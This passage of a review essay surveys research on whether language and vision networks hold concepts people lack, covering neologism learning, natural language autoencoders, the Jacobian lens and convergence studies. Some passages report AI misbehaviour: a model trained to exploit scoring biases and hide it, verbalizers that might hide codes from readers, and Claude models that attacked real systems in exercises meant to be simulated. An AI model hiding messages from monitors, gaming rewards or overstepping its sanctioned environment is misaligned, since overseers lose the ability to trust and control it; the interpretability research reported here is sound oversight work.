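Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The researchers added one new token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They then trained only the new token's embedding.

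Each training example was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ~word answer", where "~word" stands for the new token. Each example also included one answer that showed the concept, such as a single-sentence answer, and one typical answer from the model. Training adjusted the token's embedding to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Each concept had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions, and the researchers tested the embedding on 100 other questions.

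Next, the researchers asked the model what the new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. The training examples never described the concept, so the model could not just repeat a definition. For one word trained on wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers also asked it for synonyms and asked twelve open-ended questions, then had a stronger model condense the replies into one long description.

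In plug-in evaluation, the description or synonym replaces the new word in the prompt, and the researchers check whether the model still behaves in the same way. The score is

(behaviour with the replacement − normal behaviour) / (behaviour in the training answers − normal behaviour)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences.

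| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, but a high score does not guarantee that a description is correct. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be unhelpful, reply with a random word or string of characters, and make spelling mistakes. Gibberish probably counts as a wrong answer, so this description could score 127% without capturing the kind of wrong answer in the training data. A fairer test would compare the answers in several ways, including whether they are coherent sentences.

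All seven concepts are human ones, which the researchers chose so that they could check the results. The closest they came to a machine concept was a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples. The new word therefore gave people some control over a property they could not easily recognise. The plug-in scores cover only the seven simpler concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could have explained this one.

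### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the one-sentence length of the training answers. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger model that had never been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

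Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to a concept but have a similar effect on the model. According to Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, explicitly asking for a single sentence does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may describe what the new word had come to mean better than "single-sentence" does.

Some of the other synonyms may come from the training setup. The words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" all started with the embedding of "single". For the "like" word, Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which describe the starting point and had almost no effect on its use of "like". Its synonyms for the flattery word included "unique" and "unrivaled". Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, but Gemma may have listed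 the word because of its link to "single".

The phrasing of the request may also affect the answers. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so researchers need to know how much an arbitrary adjective would shorten answers. They could also ask people what "a lack answer" might be, much as Zhou and Firestone did with networks' labels for strange images. Some people might guess that it leaves things out.

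Even if people could not guess its meaning, "lack" would not be evidence of a non-human concept, because the models have attached an unexpected word to brevity, which is a human concept. The transfer to Gemini suggests that this association is not limited to one network, although Google trained both models and they may have learned from similar text.

### From activations to text and back

Learning a new word for a concept requires someone to collect examples of it, but natural language autoencoders don't need examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these autoencoders at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor,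 tries to rebuild the vector from this text alone.

If *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average vector, the share of variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. For three Claude models, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8 on one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

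This score does not require readable English, so the researchers had to encourage it in other ways. First, Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and described what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This stage alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The two copies were then trained together, with the verbalizer rewarded for closer reconstructions and penalized for moving too far from its earlier style. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

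A verbalizer could also write normal-looking English that carries a hidden code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions can also help predict what a model will do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer's text at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

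### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Many statements in these descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and advise readers to look for themes that recur from word to word.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Using only the autoencoders' descriptions of the models' activations, another language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the statements in the descriptions. These percentages may somewhat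 overstate the errors, since a correct statement about what the model was planning to write could also count as unsupported.

One example suggests how false statements in a description can be useful. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two have endings close to the real one, which may help the reconstructor find the right region of the activation space.

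Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, but doesn't have to be right about what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the reconstruction score.

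In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 statements, one at a time, in descriptions from a released autoencoder to measure how much the reconstructions depend on specific statements. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test misses some real effects, so 2% is a minimum. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstructions, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the descriptions.

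Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose correct descriptions he knew. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word reliably stood for something else. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these codes. The paraphrasing tests on the Claude models found little sign of such codes, but replacing the reconstructor with an independent one would be a good additional check.

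A reconstruction score can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations scaled to length 1. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the remaining two still average to (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected squared error as it would without the description. A verbalizer would therefore gain nothing by reporting this distinction, whether or not the concept behind it was human.

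To reward more of this information, Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trained it to remove the noise. In the example, the noisy copy might fit both right and up, and "horizontal" would rule out up. In tests on three models, the new method kept much of the gain in useful information, and false statements and writing errors increased less than with the original method.

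### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, a second method from Anthropic, starts from the effect of an activation on later words. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would change the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average these effects over 1,000 texts:

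*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer

Multiplying an activation vector by *J*, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would tend to make the model say at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out words the model is generally ready to use, rather than words that happen to come next in one text.

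The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in several middle layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby".

Each token has its own direction, and the researchers define J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually up to 25. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations but has a much larger effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts, such as particular sports, into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping one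 concept's inside part for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts, even though both changes were scaled to the same size.

The researchers found that features outside J-space mostly handle grammar and other routine matters, so the other 90% should not be taken for concepts people lack. In one test, Claude continued a passage with an adjective, as the sentence required, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. Claude used the same familiar category in both cases, but only the question brought its name into J-space.

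This share also measures something different from the 60–80% that natural language autoencoders recover. An autoencoder can use several paragraphs of text and what its reconstructor has learned about which activations tend to occur together, while J-space includes only sums of a few word directions. An activation could therefore lie almost entirely outside J-space and still be easy to rebuild from a description.

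The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show that they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases by comparing an activation with directions for candidate phrases, but the method still needs to be given the candidates. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens's top words sometimes make no sense to them. Such words could indicate a non-human concept, noise, or an ordinary concept that needs several words.

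### The nearest human concept

All these methods produce human words, so they may replace an unfamiliar concept with the closest familiar one. Pierucci and colleagues invented a representation that combines clause depth, position, punctuation and length. A verbalizer might describe it as "the end of a long legal sentence". If most examples in the training text came from legal documents, the reconstructor could learn to produce the right vector from this phrase. The description would then score well but give readers the wrong concept.

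A low reconstruction error shows that a description contains enough information for the particular reconstructor used to recover the activation closely. It doesn't show that the description is true, or that a person could use it to recognise new cases. A high error could mean that the activation contains something hard to put into words, that the verbalizer is poor, or that the description is too short.

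To check for rounding, researchers could look for inputs where the description wrongly predicts whether the representation activates. In the imagined case, they would collect ends of long legal sentences that do not activate the representation, and other texts that do. If the verbalizer gave both groups the same description, it would be missing part of the concept. They could then change the representation directly and see whether the description changed in a way that predicted the model's new behaviour.

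A test would also need human participants, because a description can work on a model without informing a person, as "lack" may do. In the studies by Lek and colleagues and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, language models did most of the reading and scoring. A better test would show one group of people the description and another only examples, as with AlphaZero's pupils, and compare how accurately each group predicts when the representation is active in new texts.

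The closest existing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read its activations with a natural language autoencoder sometimes discovered this motive without seeing the training data. But the model had learned about these biases from documents in plain English, so the words for them were already available. Researchers could instead train a model to follow an arbitrary rule that has no short description, without stating the rule in the training data. Because they would know the rule, they could check whether the autoencoder described it or something more familiar.

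## Do more capable networks become more human-like?

A network's concepts should be easier to put into words if they resemble human ones. Researchers disagree about whether the resemblance grows as networks improve. Some expect all capable learners, including people, to arrive at much the same concepts. Others expect the best networks to move past human concepts and become harder to understand again.

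### Three predictions

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect anything far away. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble almost all the information about where each molecule is, and only a few facts last, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries like this, people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and many different kinds of learners will find them. If so, a network trained on enough data about the world should acquire a concept like *tree* without being taught it.

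In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader objects that a summary can be useful without being the only useful one. Another gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Sailors who use maps find this method very hard to understand, and the navigators have the same trouble with maps. Wentworth replies that minds need not all use the same natural concepts. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but any two people who do have one will mean the same thing by it. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it also allows a network to have natural concepts that people lack.

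In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predict that as networks grow, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

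The third prediction comes from Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah expects very simple models to be easy to interpret and somewhat larger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. In his view, concepts then get clearer as models improve, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he expects them to remain crisp but become "quite alien".

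| Prediction | Do capable networks agree with each other? | Do they agree with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Yes | Yes, on everyday concepts |
| Platonic representation | Increasingly | Probably, if brains model the same reality |
| Olah's conjecture | Not addressed | More at first, then less |

The two questions in the table are separate, though people often treat them as one. Networks could all share a concept that no human has. Non-robust features may be an example, since separately trained networks share them and people barely notice them.

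### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues check whether they place the same items close together. For each item, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in each network's activations and calculate

overlap = |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂| / *k*

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two sets of neighbours. If one network's three nearest neighbours for a wolf are a dog, a fox and a cat, and the other's are a dog, a fox and a sledge, the overlap is 2/3. The final score is the average over all items.

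The first comparison covered 78 vision networks, using 1,000 photographs of places and *k* = 10. Networks that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks agreed more with each other, while weak networks disagreed in various ways. Differences in training data could explain part of this. At least 49 of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different image collection, and many of those collections were synthetic. If the weak networks were mostly the ones trained on unusual images, we would expect them to disagree even if ability had no effect on agreement.

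Comparing vision networks with language models gives a more surprising result. Huh and colleagues gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then compared which items each network placed close together. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision networks, even those never trained on text. More detailed captions also increased the agreement.

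The highest score was about 0.16, so even the best-matched pair shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

They also offer a mathematical argument for convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were drawn separately. Under certain assumptions, the best solution gives observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

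log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. If two colours each have a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.04, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and the similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. A network that learned from text would arrive at the same number as one that learned from pictures, provided each event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one text. Real data don't meet this condition. A picture can't fully convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions record the exact shape of a cloud. Any concept that depends on information found in only one kind of data is outside the argument.

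### Correcting for size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two purely statistical reasons why larger networks can also appear to agree more. The first is width. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare two networks' complete tables of similarities. When a layer has many units and the test has few items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated activations, and the score rises with the number of units. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304.

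To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network, so that the vector for a picture of a wolf might be paired with the caption for a bridge. They repeat the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

where *s* is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero. For example, if *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

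They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
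| CKNNA | Similarities among neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The evidence that items have similar neighbours across networks therefore remains, while the evidence for global convergence becomes much weaker. A further test suggested that different networks place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

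The correction weakens the original evidence less than its name suggests. Huh and colleagues chose nearest neighbours as their main measure partly because CKA showed only a weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that the comparison between local and global measures changes two things at once. CKA covers more distant items than the nearest-neighbour measure, and it depends on the exact geometry rather than only on relations between items. Relations between distant items might still match across networks.

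Local agreement also matters most for many concepts. Two networks that both place wolves next to dogs and foxes could share a concept of canines even if they disagree about how far canines are from lorries. However, the main language models in both studies date from 2022 and 2023, so we can't tell from the results what happens once models surpass people.

### Dimensions that networks share with brains

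Overall scores do not identify what networks agree about. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, broke the activations of vision networks into more than 200,000 separate dimensions and asked which ones other networks and human brains share. They studied three groups of trained networks:

- 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights
- 19 with different designs, all trained to classify the same photographs
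- 9 with the same design but different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures

They used 872 photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner. For each dimension, they tried to predict its value for each photograph from the activations of each of the other networks in the group. The median correlation between predicted and actual values is the dimension's universality. They then made the same prediction from each person's brain activity and averaged the eight correlations.

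Most dimensions were specific to one network, and brain activity predicted them poorly. It was much better at predicting the few dimensions shared by nearly all the networks in a group. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how similar it was to the brain was 0.61 for networks with different starting weights, 0.65 for networks with different designs and 0.68 for networks with different tasks.

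Part of this relationship arises because dimensions that account for a lot of the variation in a network's activations are easier to predict from almost anything. After Chen and Bonner adjusted for the dimensions' rank by variation, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. They also examined 20 untrained networks, which shared some dimensions because photographs have regular patterns of light and dark. These dimensions matched the brain much less well than the ones that trained networks shared, so learning contributes to the match.

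The shared dimensions also account for most of the resemblance usually found between networks and brains. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its representational similarity to visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by subjects such as people, sports, animals and food, but the 100 least universal had no clear organisation.

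A match with visual cortex doesn't mean a person has the concept, since people can't use or describe everything their visual system responds to. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, come closer to testing whether people have the concept. They described each of 162 vision networks by 50 dimensions, based on the similarities between its representations of 22,248 pictures of objects. People then looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common.

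People could find no shared object, idea or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The more universal a network's dimensions were, the better it predicted people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in macaque visual cortex (0.74). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions matched people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

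This is good evidence that the two kinds of agreement go together in vision. But Mahner and colleagues found that removing an unshared dimension damaged the description of a network's similarities about as much as removing a shared one. So the unreadable dimensions are a substantial part of what these networks represent, and a non-human concept could be among them. They could also be mixtures, because the method can't separate overlapping features. The same caution applies to findings that seem to depend on a random seed, as many autoencoder features do.

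The universality of a network's dimensions was almost uncorrelated with its number of weights (0.08) and its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). The Platonic hypothesis might lead us to expect better networks to share more of their dimensions, but in this collection they did not. However, the collection included few very weak networks, and universality is a different kind of agreement from shared neighbours.

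### Size, accuracy and human judgements

*Human alignment of neural network representations*, an earlier study by Muttenthaler's group, found a similar result when it compared many vision networks with people on the odd-one-out task, using the THINGS objects. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.099 with their agreement with people. Networks with different designs but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. Changing the objective while keeping the design the same changed agreement substantially.

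Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also agreed with people more. A large network may therefore seem more human-like because it was also trained on better data. Comparisons that don't hold the data constant can't separate the effects of size and data.

How human-like a network becomes depends partly on its training objective. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on hundreds of networks trained to sort pictures into a few broad categories. Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched people's similarity judgements better than all the other models tested, including leading large ones. One possible reason is that a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels has to separate many breeds of dog, and may give less weight to what all animals have in common.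 Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that standard networks differ most from people on broad categories.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that vision networks can become less like primate vision as they improve. Networks once became better models of primate perception and brain activity as their accuracy rose. On three benchmarks, they found that this trend has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use.

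In contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that networks with higher ImageNet performance agree more both with each other and with human visual cortex. This result might be compatible with the earlier one if resemblance rises over most of the range and stalls only among the most accurate networks. The results could also differ because the studies used different brain data or models.

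The answer depends on which human ability researchers test:

- **Colour.** Huh and colleagues found that the broad layout of colours learned from text or pictures resembles the layout in human perception. But *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) tested which small differences in colour count as noticeable. The best networks' regions overlapped people's by only about 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the old network VGG-16 was competitive with much larger and newer ones.
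- **Things that look wrong.** *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested 25 image generators on pictures with faults such as altered shadows or faces with upside-down eyes and mouths. Larger generators were generally more sensitive to the faults and closer to human judgements, although the link with human judgements was weaker for faces (a rank correlation of 0.375). Larger image encoders, which analyse pictures rather than generate them, were not reliably closer to people.

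Size can help with some abilities, but larger networks do not consistently have more human-like vision. Among language models, too, larger ones were reliably better at rating abstract words but not at listing what those words bring to mind.

### Crisp but alien

Olah's evidence for his conjecture was that InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. This comparison supports only the rising part of the curve, and only weakly. Daniel Filan, in a review posted under Hubinger's article, objects that researchers can't be confident about a network's concepts without knowing how it constructs them. He adds that a concept could be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's units, just as neuroscientists struggle to read ordinary human concepts from brain cells.

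Later work suggests that readability depends on more than a network's ability. Cammarata made nearly all the units in InceptionV1's last layer readable by changing the network's design without enlarging it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that vision networks had more readable features when their broad similarity judgements resembled people's. Agreement with people on fine visual detail did not have the same effect, nor did attention to the same parts of a picture. However, the reported statistics imply a comparison of only about six networks.

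The falling part of the curve is harder to test because it requires networks that are better than people. Linsley and colleagues report a decline that has the predicted shape and begins at about the predicted point, but they measured resemblance to primates, whereas the conjecture is about whether people can understand the concepts. A network could use a strategy that no primate uses but that a person could learn from a short explanation, as with DINOv2's Elsewhere features.

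As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network, then harder again. AlphaZero may have first learned something close to the human concept and later replaced it with a better one. But this is only one concept out of more than a hundred, and nobody has identified a replacement.

In a comment on the same article, Olah guessed that AlphaGo has abstractions that Go players lack, though he called this "wild speculation". He hoped that people could still understand them with effort. On his account, networks would gradually become harder to understand, and their concepts would be "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but take more and more work to learn.

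### Agreement from shared data

Even strong agreement among networks may not come from the structure of the world. Chen and Bonner point out that researchers could train a group of networks to count the red pixels in a picture. Every network in the group would share this count, but it would be of little use for anything else and have little in common with brain activity.

Ordinary training data could produce a subtler version of this effect. People choose what to photograph, usually put it near the middle of the frame and seldom keep blurred shots. Networks trained on these photos may agree because they have all learned photographers' habits. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people and may discard designs that don't.

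Shared habits of this kind would make networks agree with each other and also with people, since people took the pictures and chose the labels. Studies by Chen and Bonner and by Mahner and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement go together, but this finding can't rule out shared data as the cause of both.

Changing the training data is a better test. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on separate collections of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some dimensions, and these were again the ones most similar to the brain. Mahner and colleagues found, in a similar set of networks, that one trained only on faces had about half as much in common with other networks as those trained on varied objects did. The overlap therefore doesn't come only from training on the same pictures, though the variety of the pictures matters.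 All these collections, however, consist of photographs that people took for human purposes.

A stronger test would use pictures that nobody composed, such as frames taken at random times by cameras fixed to wild animals. If networks trained on these frames learned the same dimensions as networks trained on ordinary photographs, photographers' habits could not explain the similarity. Researchers would then have to ask people about each shared dimension separately because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks can converge on a distinction that people cannot adequately describe.

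## Could a network hold a concept that no person can grasp?

Concepts that no person can grasp are the most remote of the three grades of non-human concept. Researchers can't explain an example of one, because anyone who understood the explanation would have grasped the concept, so the case for them has to be indirect. The most general argument comes from Pierucci and colleagues, who compare the number of distinctions a network could draw with the number people could describe.

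### More properties than descriptions

A layer's state is its activations at one moment. Pierucci and colleagues define a property as any set of states. The states in which the refusal feature is strongly active form one property, and an arbitrary list of unrelated states forms another. A layer with two units that are each either on or off has four possible states. Each state can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties.

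The argument starts by treating activations as exact numbers, which gives infinitely many states. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether words, equations or computer code. We could list all such strings, shortest first, and number the properties they describe 1, 2, 3 and so on. Cantor's theorem implies that this list must leave some properties out. To see why, pick a different state for each number: *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on. Now define a new property that includes *z*₁ exactly when property 1 does not, includes *z*₂ exactly when property 2 does not, and so on. It differs from every property on the list, so it has no description. (The recipe just given doesn't count as one, because it relies on a complete list of what every description means, which no finite string could supply.)

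Real networks store activations with limited precision, so the number of states, *N*, is finite, and there are 2^*N* properties, each a set of states. Anyone could in principle describe any property by listing its states, so the remaining obstacle is the length of the description. DINOv2, the image network with the Elsewhere features, computes 768 activations for each patch of a picture. At 16 bits each, these have about 10^3699 possible combinations. Describing an arbitrary set of combinations takes one bit per combination, to record whether it is in the set. Some sets have shorter descriptions, but there are far fewer short strings than sets, so fewer than one set in 1,000 has a description at least eleven bits shorter than the full list.

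### What the count leaves open

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that almost all these properties are arbitrary. They use "representation" only for a structure that tracks some regularity and takes part in the network's computation. They call it an empirical question whether any trained model has a representation that people cannot describe.

There is also reason to think that Cantor's theorem has no bearing on that question, because a trained network is itself a finite description. Its weights and code fix how it responds to every state, so anyone could write down any distinction it uses as a calculation with those weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is as much text as 16,000 long books, but tiny next to 10^3699 bits. The distinctions the model uses must therefore be among the very small share of properties with descriptions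 short enough for a computer to handle. It is still unknown whether some of them have no description short enough for a person.

Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "An overturned expectation" roughly describes all four, but they imagine that the model's own grouping is more exact. They also note that a model's activation space contains a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That point means nothing unless the model uses it.

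The closest Pierucci and colleagues come to a real example is Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude models that reached real computer systems during security exercises that were meant to be simulated. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not, and clearer evidence did not reliably stop the attacks. Pierucci and colleagues say this should not count as evidence of a non-human representation. It shows only that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

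### Could we recognise an untranslatable scheme?

Philosophers have long debated whether a mind could have concepts that we cannot grasp. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that different groups might organise experience in ways that cannot be compared. He took two groups to have different conceptual schemes only if neither could translate the other's language, and asked what reason we would have to think an activity was a language if we could not translate it.

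One answer is that the language organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things, and we could understand it only by picking out much the same ones. Another answer is that the language fits the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He thinks we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which is a translation.

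Davidson also argues that interpretation has to start from agreement. If a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a slightly different type of sailing boat, they probably use the word differently than we do. We can only conclude this by assuming that they see roughly what we see. An interpreter who assumed that a speaker was wrong about nearly everything could not begin to work out what the speaker meant.

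This argument is strong against a wholly alien scheme but much weaker against a single alien concept. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate that matches nothing in another, because we can make sense of the gap once we have translated the rest. Pierucci and colleagues expect language models to share many concepts with people, so they have in mind local gaps like this.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, go further and argue that we might recognise an activity as intelligent sorting even if none of our categories sort things the same way. Davidson's method also requires a speaker with something like beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and traces the cause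 to something shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. It may be an unnamed disease, or it may fit no existing category of cause. People would at least know that the system had found a category, and they might learn it from examples. A system that drew maps by its own evolving conventions, mixing space, time and politics, could be harder to understand, because people might not know what kind of statement a map expressed.

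Cappelen and Dever also suggest that the facts that give an AI system's states their meaning may differ from those that give human words theirs. Philosophers have variously proposed that a word gets its meaning from the speaker's intentions, shared conventions or the word's causal history. On the causal view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. A language model may have no intentions, so its sentence "Lucie is high risk" might not mean what it would mean from a person. Cappelen and Dever still expect a justification for any alternative account. Someone who claims that a pet rock says "it's snowing" because of its quartz crystals must explain why crystals would give it meaning at all. Anyone who attributes alien content to a network must give a similar explanation, and Cappelen and Dever describe much of their discussion as exploratory.

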